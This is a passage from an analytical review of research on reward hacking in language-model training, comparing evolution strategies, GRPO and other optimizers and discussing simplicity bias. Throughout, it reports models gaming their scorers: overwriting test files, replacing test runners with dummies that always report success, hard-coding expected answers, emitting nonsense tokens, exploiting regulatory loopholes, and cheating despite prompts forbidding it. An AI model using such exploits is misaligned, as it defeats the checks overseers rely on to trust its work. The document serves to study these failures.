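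The main evidence that evolution strategies hack language-model rewards less often is the experiment on concise answers by Qiu and colleagues, in which only GRPO produced nonsense symbols. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on just two prompts, a sum whose answer is "8" and a question about penguins whose answer is "No". Because the reward depends only on length, nonsense of the right length earns the same reward as these answers. The maximum reward therefore doesn't determine which of them the search finds, but noise can in principle. If two peaks are equally high, the cloud average is higher at the broader one, however small σ is.

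The nonsense appeared only in some runs with a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01. The averages below are for the settings with a reward above 0.85 on eight new prompts.

| Method | KL penalty | Average reward | KL divergence from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, hacked runs left out | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 |
| GRPO, hacked runs left out | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 |
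| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.27 |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.81 |

Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of these averages, so the first two rows describe only the runs without hacking. This may be why GRPO seems to have stayed closer to the original model without a penalty than with one, but with at most four runs per row, the difference could also be chance. The table doesn't give the number of hacked runs, so we can't estimate how often GRPO hacked or how likely the evolution strategy was to avoid hacking by luck.

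The rewards are also further from the maximum than they look. On this scale, 1 is a perfect length and 0 is an error of 2,000 characters. If the scale is linear, an average reward of 0.919 means that answers missed the ideal length by about 160 characters on average. A model that answered all eight test prompts with one stray symbol would miss by fewer than two characters on average and earn 0.999, so the evolution strategy earned a good deal less than the exploit would have. Training beyond 1,000 steps wouldn't necessarily have pushed the model towards nonsense, because the optimizer never saw the test prompts, and an honest short answer already earns the maximum on the two prompts it did see. This weakens an optimum theorist's possible reply that the search hadn't finished.

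Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is the smoothing that comes from averaging over a cloud. The other is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that happens to score well, whereas the copies in the evolution strategy always choose their most likely token. Suppose the original model begins an answer with its usual word 90 percent of the time and with a stray symbol 1 percent of the time. GRPO will sample the symbol about once in every 100 answers. A noisy copy will produce it only if the noise closes the gap between the two tokens' logits, which is ln 90, or about 4.5.

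The second explanation concerns which behaviours the search encounters, rather than the shape of the peaks. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the methods differed in both respects. Shrinking σ while the copies still choose their most likely tokens could separate them. Nonsense should then become more common if smoothing had prevented it, but not if the lack of token sampling had.

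### Whether more copies would bring the exploit back

One objection is that an evolution strategy and reinforcement learning both estimate how average reward changes with the parameters, so with enough samples they should find the same exploits. Once a perturbed copy of the parameters lands on an exploit, the update moves the centre of the search towards that copy, so more copies land on the exploit at the next step and the centre keeps moving towards it.

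Suppose that 29 of 30 copies earn the same reward and one earns more by exploiting the scorer. With the settings that Qiu and colleagues used, the centre moves about 9 percent of the way towards that copy. How much more the copy earns makes no difference because the method, like GRPO, divides rewards by their standard deviation. If a copy needs noise of at least three standard deviations in a particular direction to reach the exploit, one such update raises its chance of doing so from 0.13 percent to about 0.32 percent.

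Using more copies makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't change what the method estimates. In the example with two peaks and σ = 0.3, even with unlimited copies, a cloud centred on the exploit would average 0.32 and one centred on the intended behaviour would average 0.77. The search is pulled towards an exploit only while moving closer to it raises the average of the whole cloud.

However, the objection holds when the policies around the exploit earn as much reward as those anywhere else. Suppose honest policies form a flat plateau with a reward of 0.8, and the exploit is a spike on it with a reward of 1.0. The spike is so narrow that only 4 percent of a cloud of copies centred on it would hit it. That cloud averages 0.808, slightly more than the plateau, so with enough copies the evolution strategy drifts onto the spike. The engineer then discards the copies and keeps the centre,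 which exploits the scorer every time. Random variation would usually hide the 0.008 difference with 30 copies but not with many thousands, so a small experiment could make an evolution strategy look safer than it would be at a larger scale. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers with more hardware could use larger populations.

### Similar accuracy in different places

If evolution strategies and GRPO find different kinds of solution, the difference might show in the weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with each method, without a KL penalty, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. On the puzzles, accuracy rose from 20.5 percent to 75.1 percent with 100 steps of the evolution strategy and to 74.5 percent with GRPO. But the evolution strategy moved the weights a distance of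 87.3, while GRPO moved them only 1.00, in a nearly perpendicular direction. When they trained the model on the four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy's total movement was 87 to 107 times GRPO's.

Almost all of that movement had nothing to do with the reward. Hoy and colleagues show that on a completely flat reward, an evolution strategy with learning rate α, N copies and d parameters wanders a typical distance of

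α·√(T·d/N)

in T steps. For their settings this is 0.00075·√(100 × 4 billion / 30), or about 86.6, nearly the full 87.3. Most directions in such a large network hardly affect performance on the task, so the random drift along them does little harm there.

They also tested models at points on the straight line between the final evolution strategy model and the final GRPO model, and found no large drop in accuracy anywhere along it, even though the two models' weights are far apart. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the models behave differently, and two optimizers that end up far apart may still use the same exploits.

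By KL divergence, a direct measure of behaviour, neither method consistently changed the model less. On the puzzles, the evolution strategy changed the model's outputs slightly less than GRPO did (0.23 against 0.29), consistent with Qiu and colleagues' findings. In the later chemistry training it changed them far more (1.10 against 0.07), and training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to reading questions by 0.23, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the evolution strategy's model had lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while GRPO's had gained 0.8. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the evolution strategy's advantage in KL divergence "is not universal". These results weaken the case for expecting evolution strategies to hack less because they stay closer to the original model.

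The measurements also pose a problem for the smoothing explanation. With noise of 0.0015 per parameter, each copy lies about 95 from the centre, but this distance is spread over four billion directions, so the noise along any one of them is typically only 0.0015. GRPO moved 1.00 along its direction. Noise that small barely blurs an exploit that depends only on moving far enough in one direction. It could penalize an exploit that breaks when many parameters each change slightly, but nobody can tell from an exploit's definition whether it would break this way.

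This would be fairly easy to check. An experimenter could add the noise an evolution strategy uses to a GRPO model that answers with nonsense symbols and to a model that gives honest short answers, then compare how much reward each loses, as Lehman and colleagues did with their walkers. If the hacked model loses no more than the honest one, smoothing didn't protect the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

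### Later evidence on evolutionary search

In their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qiu and colleagues still list a lower tendency to hack rewards among the advantages of evolution strategies. Newer comparisons add little support for this, because they mostly measure other things. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares how many problems a model can solve in several attempts. Averaged over four benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 45.6 percent on one attempt after GRPO and 44.0 percent after an evolution strategy. With 32 attempts, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead, at 89.3 percent to GRPO's 89.0, but the untrained model solved more than either, at 89.6 percent. The difference would probably be larger if GRPO had made the model abandon many of its alternative solutions and the evolution strategy hadn't.

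Evolutionary search does not by itself prevent hacking. An evolution strategy found the scoring bug in Q*bert, and hacks are common in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and the search builds on those that score well. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, one user found the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve's developers had collected common patterns that lead to hacks, and a separate critique agent used these to check each experiment before the search began. The agent caught many problems, but hacks still often appeared during the search.

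AlphaEvolve and the method that Qiu and colleagues used are both called evolutionary, but AlphaEvolve varies code instead of weights, and it scores each program individually instead of averaging over many random variations. A random change to almost any character of an exploit such as a redefined list would probably break it. A search that averaged over such changes would therefore give the exploit a low score, while AlphaEvolve can keep it unchanged. AlphaEvolve also uses a language model to write its changes, and the model's knowledge of how programs work lets it propose in one step a trick that random edits would almost never produce.

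Restricting the directions of search can also delay an exploit within reinforcement learning. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that hacked than in clean ones. They then removed the part of each gradient outside a set of directions taken from clean training. On mathematical reasoning tasks, the model took longer to start exploiting a shortcut and kept more of its ability to do the task. Removing directions can only shrink the class of policies, so by Wahi's result it can't increase the largest gap. But the restriction only delayed the shortcut, which suggests that the allowed directions still contained some version of it.

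## Inductive bias: which behaviours a learner favours from the start

Two exploits can earn the same reward and be reachable by the same search, yet a network may produce one of them far more often. For example, a small network that reads seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer can be fully described by a table of 128 answers, one for each possible combination of inputs. A faulty scorer might give full marks to two wrong tables, one with "yes" for every answer and one as irregular as 128 coin tosses. An optimizer that redraws all the weights at random until a network gets full marks would then almost certainly return the all-"yes" table.

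The network has an inductive bias towards one of the two tables because more weight settings produce it. Reward, the search rule and the limits of the class can't explain the bias, because both tables earn the same reward, the search rule draws weights without regard to the table they produce, and the network can express both tables. The bias comes from the parameterization, but a list of the behaviours the network can express would not reveal it.

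### Simplicity bias in random and trained networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a network with seven such inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each table appeared. Some tables recurred often, and all the common ones had short descriptions. If all 2¹²⁸ possible tables (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats.

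The table in place r on the list, from most to least common, had a probability close to 1/(r·ln 2¹²⁸). If that curve holds for the whole list, the most common table appears about once in 89 draws and the rarest about once in 3 × 10⁴⁰. Theory predicts a ceiling of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(b − a·K(f)),

where P(f) is the chance that random weights produce the behaviour f, K(f) is roughly the length of its shortest description in bits, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the ceiling. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*, and the same formula describes how often random RNA sequences fold into each shape, a bias in biological variation.

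Real training doesn't draw weights at random, so the bias might disappear when an optimizer sets them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* using stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard way of training networks, and it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks on the same data, stopping each one once it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often the networks gave each set of answers to the test examples, and compared this with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same answers.

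The two probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network and four variants of SGD. All these networks had a perfect training score, so the score can't explain why some sets of answers were much more common than others. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the network and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect. However, their estimate for random weights used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and all four SGD variants follow gradients.

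### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested "guess and check", an optimizer that uses no gradients and instead draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. It is far too slow for large problems, so they used two classes of images, between 2 and 32 training examples, and a network with more than ten thousand weights. Such a network can fit all the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The guessed networks nevertheless did about as well on the test images as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data occupy a much larger volume than those that don't.

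In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared only networks with similar training loss, after correcting for the size of the weights, and that SGD would do much better without this restriction. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a more serious problem with the comparison, which was that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. A network with such weights gives very confident answers, so as soon as the answers are right, the loss is tiny and training practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on the test images from this start and 96.3 percent from a standard start. Guessing averaged 82.8 percent and did equally well with either range of weights, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class the network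 predicts.

So the original evidence for near-equality came partly from handicapped training. The latest experiment, in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), suggests that the amount of data also matters. It used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. A method from statistical physics gave an estimate of how many of the weight settings that fit all the training examples reach each level of test accuracy. Random sampling from those settings would almost always give the most common level. The table shows how many percentage points above that level SGD scored on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

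| Images and network | 30 training examples | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base network | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, base network | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's advantage shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600 it shrank in only three and grew slightly in the other three, though by amounts small enough to be noise. The trend is real, but we can't tell from these data whether the advantage would eventually vanish.

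There is also a proof that points towards the network. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d also explains the data, the large network's error rate on new data is at most about

w·d·W·D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 2, the numerator is 100,000, although the network has about nine million weights. The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, because most of the large network's remaining weights can vary without affecting the answers. Networks that fit the data by some complicated rule leave fewer weights free and therefore take up less room.

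Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt some of the training labels. If the wrong labels are few enough, a random network that reproduces all of them still answers most new inputs correctly. By analogy, a scorer with a few isolated errors may do less harm than one whose error follows a simple rule, such as accepting "{" on most problems.

### What a new optimizer would inherit

If the bias lies in the network, it remains when a new optimizer trains the same network. When several exploits tie for the maximum reward, simplicity bias would then favour the one with the shortest description, whichever optimizer is used. Some exploits that spread in earlier experiments fit this pattern, such as copying a hint or always writing "{".

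The replies to Chiang and colleagues limit this forecast. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment, SGD still scored 7 to 12 points higher than random sampling after 600 examples, so the optimizer added its own bias. That bias was largest when there were few examples to fit. A scorer that checks very little leaves many behaviours tied, much as a small training set does, so the choice of optimizer may matter most with the scorers that are easiest to exploit. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments involved an exploit or a language model.

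The results also differ on which networks have the helpful bias. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width helped SGD but not guessing, and extra depth hurt both. Pakman and colleagues found that width generally helped random sampling too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified model called matrix factorization, that guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. The bias therefore depends on the particular network and task.

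### Pretraining as a shared bias

Optimizers of language models usually start from a pretrained model, which developers have often also fine-tuned on worked examples. Every later optimizer therefore starts from a model with the same behavioural tendencies, which determine the propensity part of exposure.

*Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, shows how little earlier training it takes to create such a preference. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini for 16,000 worked solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these (roughly 190) were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes altered the checking code, without being asked to, when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They fine-tuned models on this collection and then trained them with GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone then cheated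 on 96.3 percent of puzzles.

They then removed the cheats from the collection and repeated the training with the same model, scorer and reinforcement learning. This time the model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. Since the exploit was available and earned the same reward in both runs, the difference must have come from those 190 or so examples.

The form of the cheating also differed between models. A model could make its program pass by rewriting the test file or by changing the numbers in the puzzle. When the seven-billion-parameter model cheated, it almost always edited the tests so that they accepted anything, much as o4-mini had. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone never edited the tests, but changed the target number to match a sum it could already do. Both methods earned full reward, so the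 reward maximum can't explain why the models chose differently. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning examples. That is plausible, but the models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

The larger model learned more than a single exploit. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a language-model monitor classed 3 percent of the larger model's passing solutions as cheating before any of this training and 38 percent after it. These solutions cheated by writing the visible tests' expected answers into the program, which neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning had directly rewarded.

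### Why some models are harder to corrupt

Other researchers have found it surprisingly hard to get models to exploit at all. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen 3 models on about 750 programming problems, with 26 types of exploitable scorer and a hint about the exploit in each problem. The team tried many versions of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of exploitation rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were faulty attempts at a real solution that passed weak tests.

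EleutherAI then fine-tuned Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the scorers about 25 percent of the time, and Qwen 3 did so less than 5 percent of the time. The two models had similar ability to exploit the scorers but very different tendencies to do so.

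This is good evidence that a starting model has a bias that its abilities don't reveal, but Qwen 3 models can still learn to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an environment where a smaller Qwen 3 model learns to overwrite its tests. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model also cheated heavily in *Countdown-Code* after fine-tuning. The bias seems limited to particular exploits in particular settings.

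In a follow-up with GPT-OSS, EleutherAI studied how exploits first appear during fine-tuning. It found 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, and for 62.5 percent of them the model's reasoning did not mention exploiting, cheating or bypassing anything. Later in training, when exploits were common, only 16.7 percent lacked such words. The early exploits looked like accidents, and the more complicated types generally appeared later. A model may therefore first produce an exploit because it is biased towards certain ways of writing code, without any tendency to look for exploits.

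According to Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic also reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to discover exploits without help. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that learns to exploit its training environments becomes misaligned in other ways. They gave the model knowledge of the exploits in advance, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents that describe them.

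In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing three exploits, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run. After training on these documents, the models mentioned the exploits in 25 to 30 percent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent before. But they almost never used the exploits unless the prompt encouraged it.

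Both models from the fully open Olmo family then reliably learned to exploit in both of their reinforcement learning runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. Even the Olmo models needed extra exploration, with more answers per question and a looser cap on how much an update could strengthen rare answers. Golechha and colleagues took Olmo before its post-training and gave it only brief instruction tuning, while GPT-OSS came with all of OpenAI's post-training, which may be what made it resistant.

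GPT-OSS was the model more prone to exploit in EleutherAI's tests and the less prone one here, so neither result describes a fixed trait of the family. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks without telling either model about the exploits. Both learned to exploit with the help of a curriculum that encouraged exploration.

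### Whether reward pressure overrides a bias

An optimum theorist can reasonably reply that a bias may determine which exploit appears first and how long it takes, but enough reward pressure will override it. The replicator equation supports this, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the bias. A bias of 10³⁹ to one, like the largest in Valle Pérez and colleagues' network, would cause a delay only 6.5 times as long as a bias of a million to one.

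The reply has two limits. Reward pressure can't override a bias between exploits that earn the same reward, such as editing the tests and editing the puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. It also can't favour an exploit that the optimizer never samples.

A fair test needs an exploit that earns more reward than the behaviour the bias favours. Golechha and colleagues met this condition by choosing programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them. In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings of the KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues also trained the smaller Olmo model with six additions to the prompt, some permitting exploits and some forbidding them. It learned to exploit in every case, soonest when the prompt asked for it. This is the result to expect if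 the reply is right, although a sentence in a prompt is probably a weaker bias than one that pretraining has built into the weights.

Yudelson and Ivanov found something similar when they added a stern prohibition partway through training. Exploitation fell but soon recovered. The model already had a strong habit of exploiting by then, so the result shows that the prohibition was weak, not that reward can overcome a strong bias against exploiting.

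Other results are less favourable to the reply. When Khalifa and colleagues used prompts that forbade their fine-tuned Qwen model to edit the tests, cheating stayed below 20 percent. Under the strictest prompt, correct solutions also fell to zero, so the model passed less than a fifth of the time, even though its fine-tuning data had contained an exploit that would have passed every time. The researchers describe this as a collapse, so the training may have broken down.

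A three-billion-parameter Llama model in the same environment cheated less than 20 percent of the time after fine-tuning on the original collection, which had about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples. The same model had reached about 80 percent in the runs with 2,000 examples, even when only 100 of them were cheats. The final level of cheating therefore depended on what the model had learned beforehand, and apparently more on the proportion of cheats than on their number. But the larger collection also contained far more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at earning the same reward honestly. The result for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which hardly ever cheated even after fine-tuning, is ambiguous for the same reason.

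GPT-OSS's failure to learn from the invented documents is more relevant to the reply, because honest work on those hard problems earned so little reward. The model knew about an available exploit that would have earned far more, but it still didn't learn to use it in training. The same models did learn the exploits when the prompt described them. If the model never sampled an exploit in the failed runs, more reward would have made no difference, so "enough pressure" has to include enough exploration.

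Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment came close to providing a decisive test. On one group of tasks, GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or read out the expected answers, while Kimi mostly hard-coded the expected answers into its programs. These methods didn't work on every task, but both models also found one that did, replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. It had not become either model's main exploit by the end of training, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run. If it had become the main exploit of both, the models' different biases would have affected only which exploits they used before it and how long they took to adopt it.

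## Different optimizers tested on the same environment

GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 were different starting models given much the same training. To find out whether optimizers share exploits, an experimenter has to vary the optimizer instead, keeping the environment the same. She should give each optimizer the same reward and budget, classify the exploits by a single rule, and compare the overlap with what chance would produce.

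Giving two optimizers equal budgets is difficult because a budget can be measured in scored answers or in computing time. If reinforcement learning and best-of-n each get 60 scored answers, reinforcement learning also uses computing power to update the weights, and best-of-n could have used that power to draw more answers. Counting scored answers is better for studying exploration, while counting computing time is better for a developer who wants to know how much computation it takes to find an exploit.

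### Overlap and chance

Suppose an environment has 20 exploits, all equally easy to find, and two optimizers find five each. Every exploit on the first optimizer's list has a 5 in 20 chance of being on the second's, so the lists share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 exploits on average. In general, optimizers that find k₁ and k₂ of m exploits share k₁k₂/m on average by chance. The two lists in this example share at least one exploit 81 percent of the time, so a single shared exploit is little evidence of anything beyond chance. They share three or more 7 percent of the time, and four or more only about once in 200.

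Real exploits are not equally easy to find. If each optimizer finds each of five easy exploits with probability 0.7 and each of the other 15 with probability 0.1, it still finds five on average. But two optimizers now share an average of 5 × 0.7² + 15 × 0.1² = 2.6, about twice the chance level, even if all 20 exploits earn the same reward. Overlap above chance is therefore evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be the reward or how easy certain exploits are to find.

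Comparing two runs of the same optimizer also helps. If two GRPO runs share four of five exploits while GRPO and an evolution strategy share only one, the search method probably matters. If both pairs overlap equally, the scorer or the starting model is a better explanation.

Larger budgets make the raw count of shared exploits less useful, because long lists have to overlap:

| Exploits each optimizer finds, out of 20 | Shared by chance | Fewest they can share |
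|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 10 |
| 18 | 16.2 | 16 |

With a large budget, a better measure is whether the optimizers end up mainly using the same exploit. If the optimum explanation is right, agreement should rise towards 100 percent whenever one exploit earns the most, because runs using other exploits eventually switch to it. If reachability is right, optimizers with the same starting model may agree most at small budgets, when they all pick up the same easy exploits. They can then settle permanently on different exploits, even though one earns more.

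Such a comparison can only separate the two explanations if some rare exploits earn more than the common ones.

### Four searches through 32 regulations

The closest thing to such a comparison is SocioHack, a set of simulated regulations from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* by Liu, Mou and colleagues. For its main part, they removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes in 32 real regulations. An optimizer is given the rules and the scoring, then writes a plan in ordinary language. Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, calculates the score, and judges whether the plan exploits a loophole that one of the removed amendments had closed.

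Each method could generate up to 60 plans per regulation. In iterative prompting, an unchanged model writes new plans while the list of forbidden exploits grows. The evolutionary search combines and rewrites earlier plans. Liu and colleagues also built 20 synthetic regulations with planted loopholes and rewrote each in a fictional setting, such as a magical academy. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found, averaged over regulations.

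| Method | Real regulations, first plan only | Real, all plans | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-n | 33.75 | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 43.44 | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Iterative prompting | 31.87 | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

The paper doesn't report which loopholes the methods had in common, and the percentages aren't enough to work out how many they shared. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 320 loopholes, or ten per regulation. If that total is right, reinforcement learning found about 6.1 per regulation and best-of-n about 5.4, so they shared between about 1.5 and 5.4 on average. That overlap could be much lower or much higher than the chance level, which is about 3.3 if results were similar across regulations.

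Even with the full lists, the chance level would be hard to calculate, because one plan can exploit many loopholes at once. In the airline regulation, one plan from reinforcement learning matched nine of the ten amendments. It combined booking a flight beyond the real destination, travelling with only carry-on luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and keeping frequent flyer accounts away from unusual bookings. Two optimizers that each wrote one such plan would share at least eight loopholes. For every method, the first successful plan accounted for between 63 and 81 percent of all the loopholes that method found. It would be better to count each plan as one discovery and check whether two methods wrote similar plans.

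The four methods also share a prior, since they all start from what Qwen3-30B-A3B tends to write, and the evolutionary search begins with a population of plans produced by best-of-n. Any overlap in the loopholes they find could therefore come from pretraining, especially since the model's training data may have described the real loopholes. Liu and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning with four other models from the Qwen and Gemma families, which found 46 to 52 percent of the loopholes. Comparing which loopholes each model found would show how much the results depend on the starting model.

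Reinforcement learning's lead over best-of-n may have little to do with learning. The lead was 10.6 percentage points after the first plan and 7.5 at the end. If the first plan came early in training, the updates had little time to produce the lead, which may instead come from how each method selected the plans that counted.

The methods didn't face quite the same task either. In reinforcement learning and iterative prompting, each successful exploit led to a new rule against it, which the model then had to obey. In best-of-n, the model wrote all 60 plans under the original rules and could repeat an exploit without penalty. The scores therefore measure how many loopholes each method covers, and in the first two methods the new rules pushed the model to find different ones. The scores don't show which exploit each method would settle on if the rules stayed the same, which is mainly what the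 optimum explanation is about.

The synthetic and fictional regulations allow a more direct test because each pair has the same structure, reward values and effects of actions, and therefore the same reward maximum. Best-of-n found 44 percent of the loopholes in the synthetic versions and 61 percent in the fictional ones. The change of wording moved it from last place to first, as one would expect if its discoveries depend on what the model readily writes. Reinforcement learning's total hardly changed, which a supporter of the optimum explanation could cite as a sign that it follows the reward more closely. But it may have found different loopholes in the two versions, and the judge may have found it easier to match plans with amendments in the fictional ones.

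At this budget, at least one optimizer fell well short of the maximum. In a regulation about social media engagement, the best plan from iterative prompting scored 720, and reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as much. Reinforcement learning still missed known loopholes when Liu and colleagues extended it from 10 to 100 rounds on five regulations. It found 70 or 80 percent of them in four of the regulations but only 30 percent in the rules for the National Basketball Association's salary cap. It reached its best scores by round 50 but kept finding new loopholes until the end.

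### One rewarded sentence and three algorithms

An experimenter who designs the exploit knows the reward maximum in advance. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an exploit for models that answer questions about images. A good model answers harmless questions and refuses risky ones, but the reward was calculated the same way for both. It was 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long answers. A model therefore gets the maximum reward by replying to every question with the 5-point sentence.

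One experiment compared GRPO with two related algorithms. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes how it limits updates. All three started from a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers and trained for two passes over 500 questions. Another model then judged what share of test answers were hacks.

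GRPO ended with hack rates of 48 to 53 percent across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and RLOO with 67 to 68 percent. DAPO's rate was 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters, about the same as RLOO's, but fell to 48.5 percent at 4 billion and 45.5 percent at 8 billion, the lowest of all at that size. A ranking based on the smallest model would therefore not have held for DAPO in the larger ones.

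All three algorithms moved towards refusing, which is the direction the optimum explanation predicted. This is a weak test of the explanation because the exploit was also easy to reach. The starting model could already refuse, and near misses earned a point. The judge counted any needless refusal or generic answer as a hack, so the hacking rate doesn't show how often each model used the rewarded sentence.

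The optimum explanation fits the different hack rates less well, unless training stopped too early. That is plausible, because in the smallest model RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest. RLOO may even have reached the optimum. The judge didn't count refusing a risky question as a hack, so a model that refused everything would have a hack rate well below 100 percent. A ceiling of 67 or 68 percent would explain why RLOO's rate was almost identical at every model size and matched DAPO's in the smallest model. A longer run could test whether GRPO reaches the same rate.

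Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists hacking longer because dividing by the standard deviation reduces the effect of extreme rewards. If one answer in a group of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, the answer that earns 5 gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. Dividing all rewards by ten would have reduced RLOO's figure to 0.6 and left GRPO's unchanged. The scale of the reward could therefore matter as much as the algorithm, although the rest of the training procedure often compensates for such changes. DAPO appears to have used the same division as GRPO, yet the smallest model hacked as much under DAPO as under RLOO, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

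All three algorithms are closely related and sample answers from the same model. Even if they agreed perfectly, we could infer little about an evolution strategy, which in the experiment on concise answers did not lead to the nonsense symbols that GRPO did.

### Older comparisons

Some of the earliest comparisons used Atari games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested their own simple evolution strategy and a reimplementation of OpenAI's on eight games. In one of three long runs on Q*bert, the simple strategy found the bug that makes the platforms blink and the score soar. OpenAI's strategy evidently didn't find it, since the average scores of its three long runs ranged from 4,300 to 12,775 points. But if it had the same one-in-three chance of finding the bug in each run, it would miss it in all three about 30 percent of the time.

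Even the successful network didn't use the bug reliably. According to the preprint by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. The published version corrects the preprint's account of the other exploit, in which the player lures an enemy off the platform. The game never counts the player's jump as a lost life, so there is no life to win back. This bug was already known. Neither version reports how many runs learned this trick.

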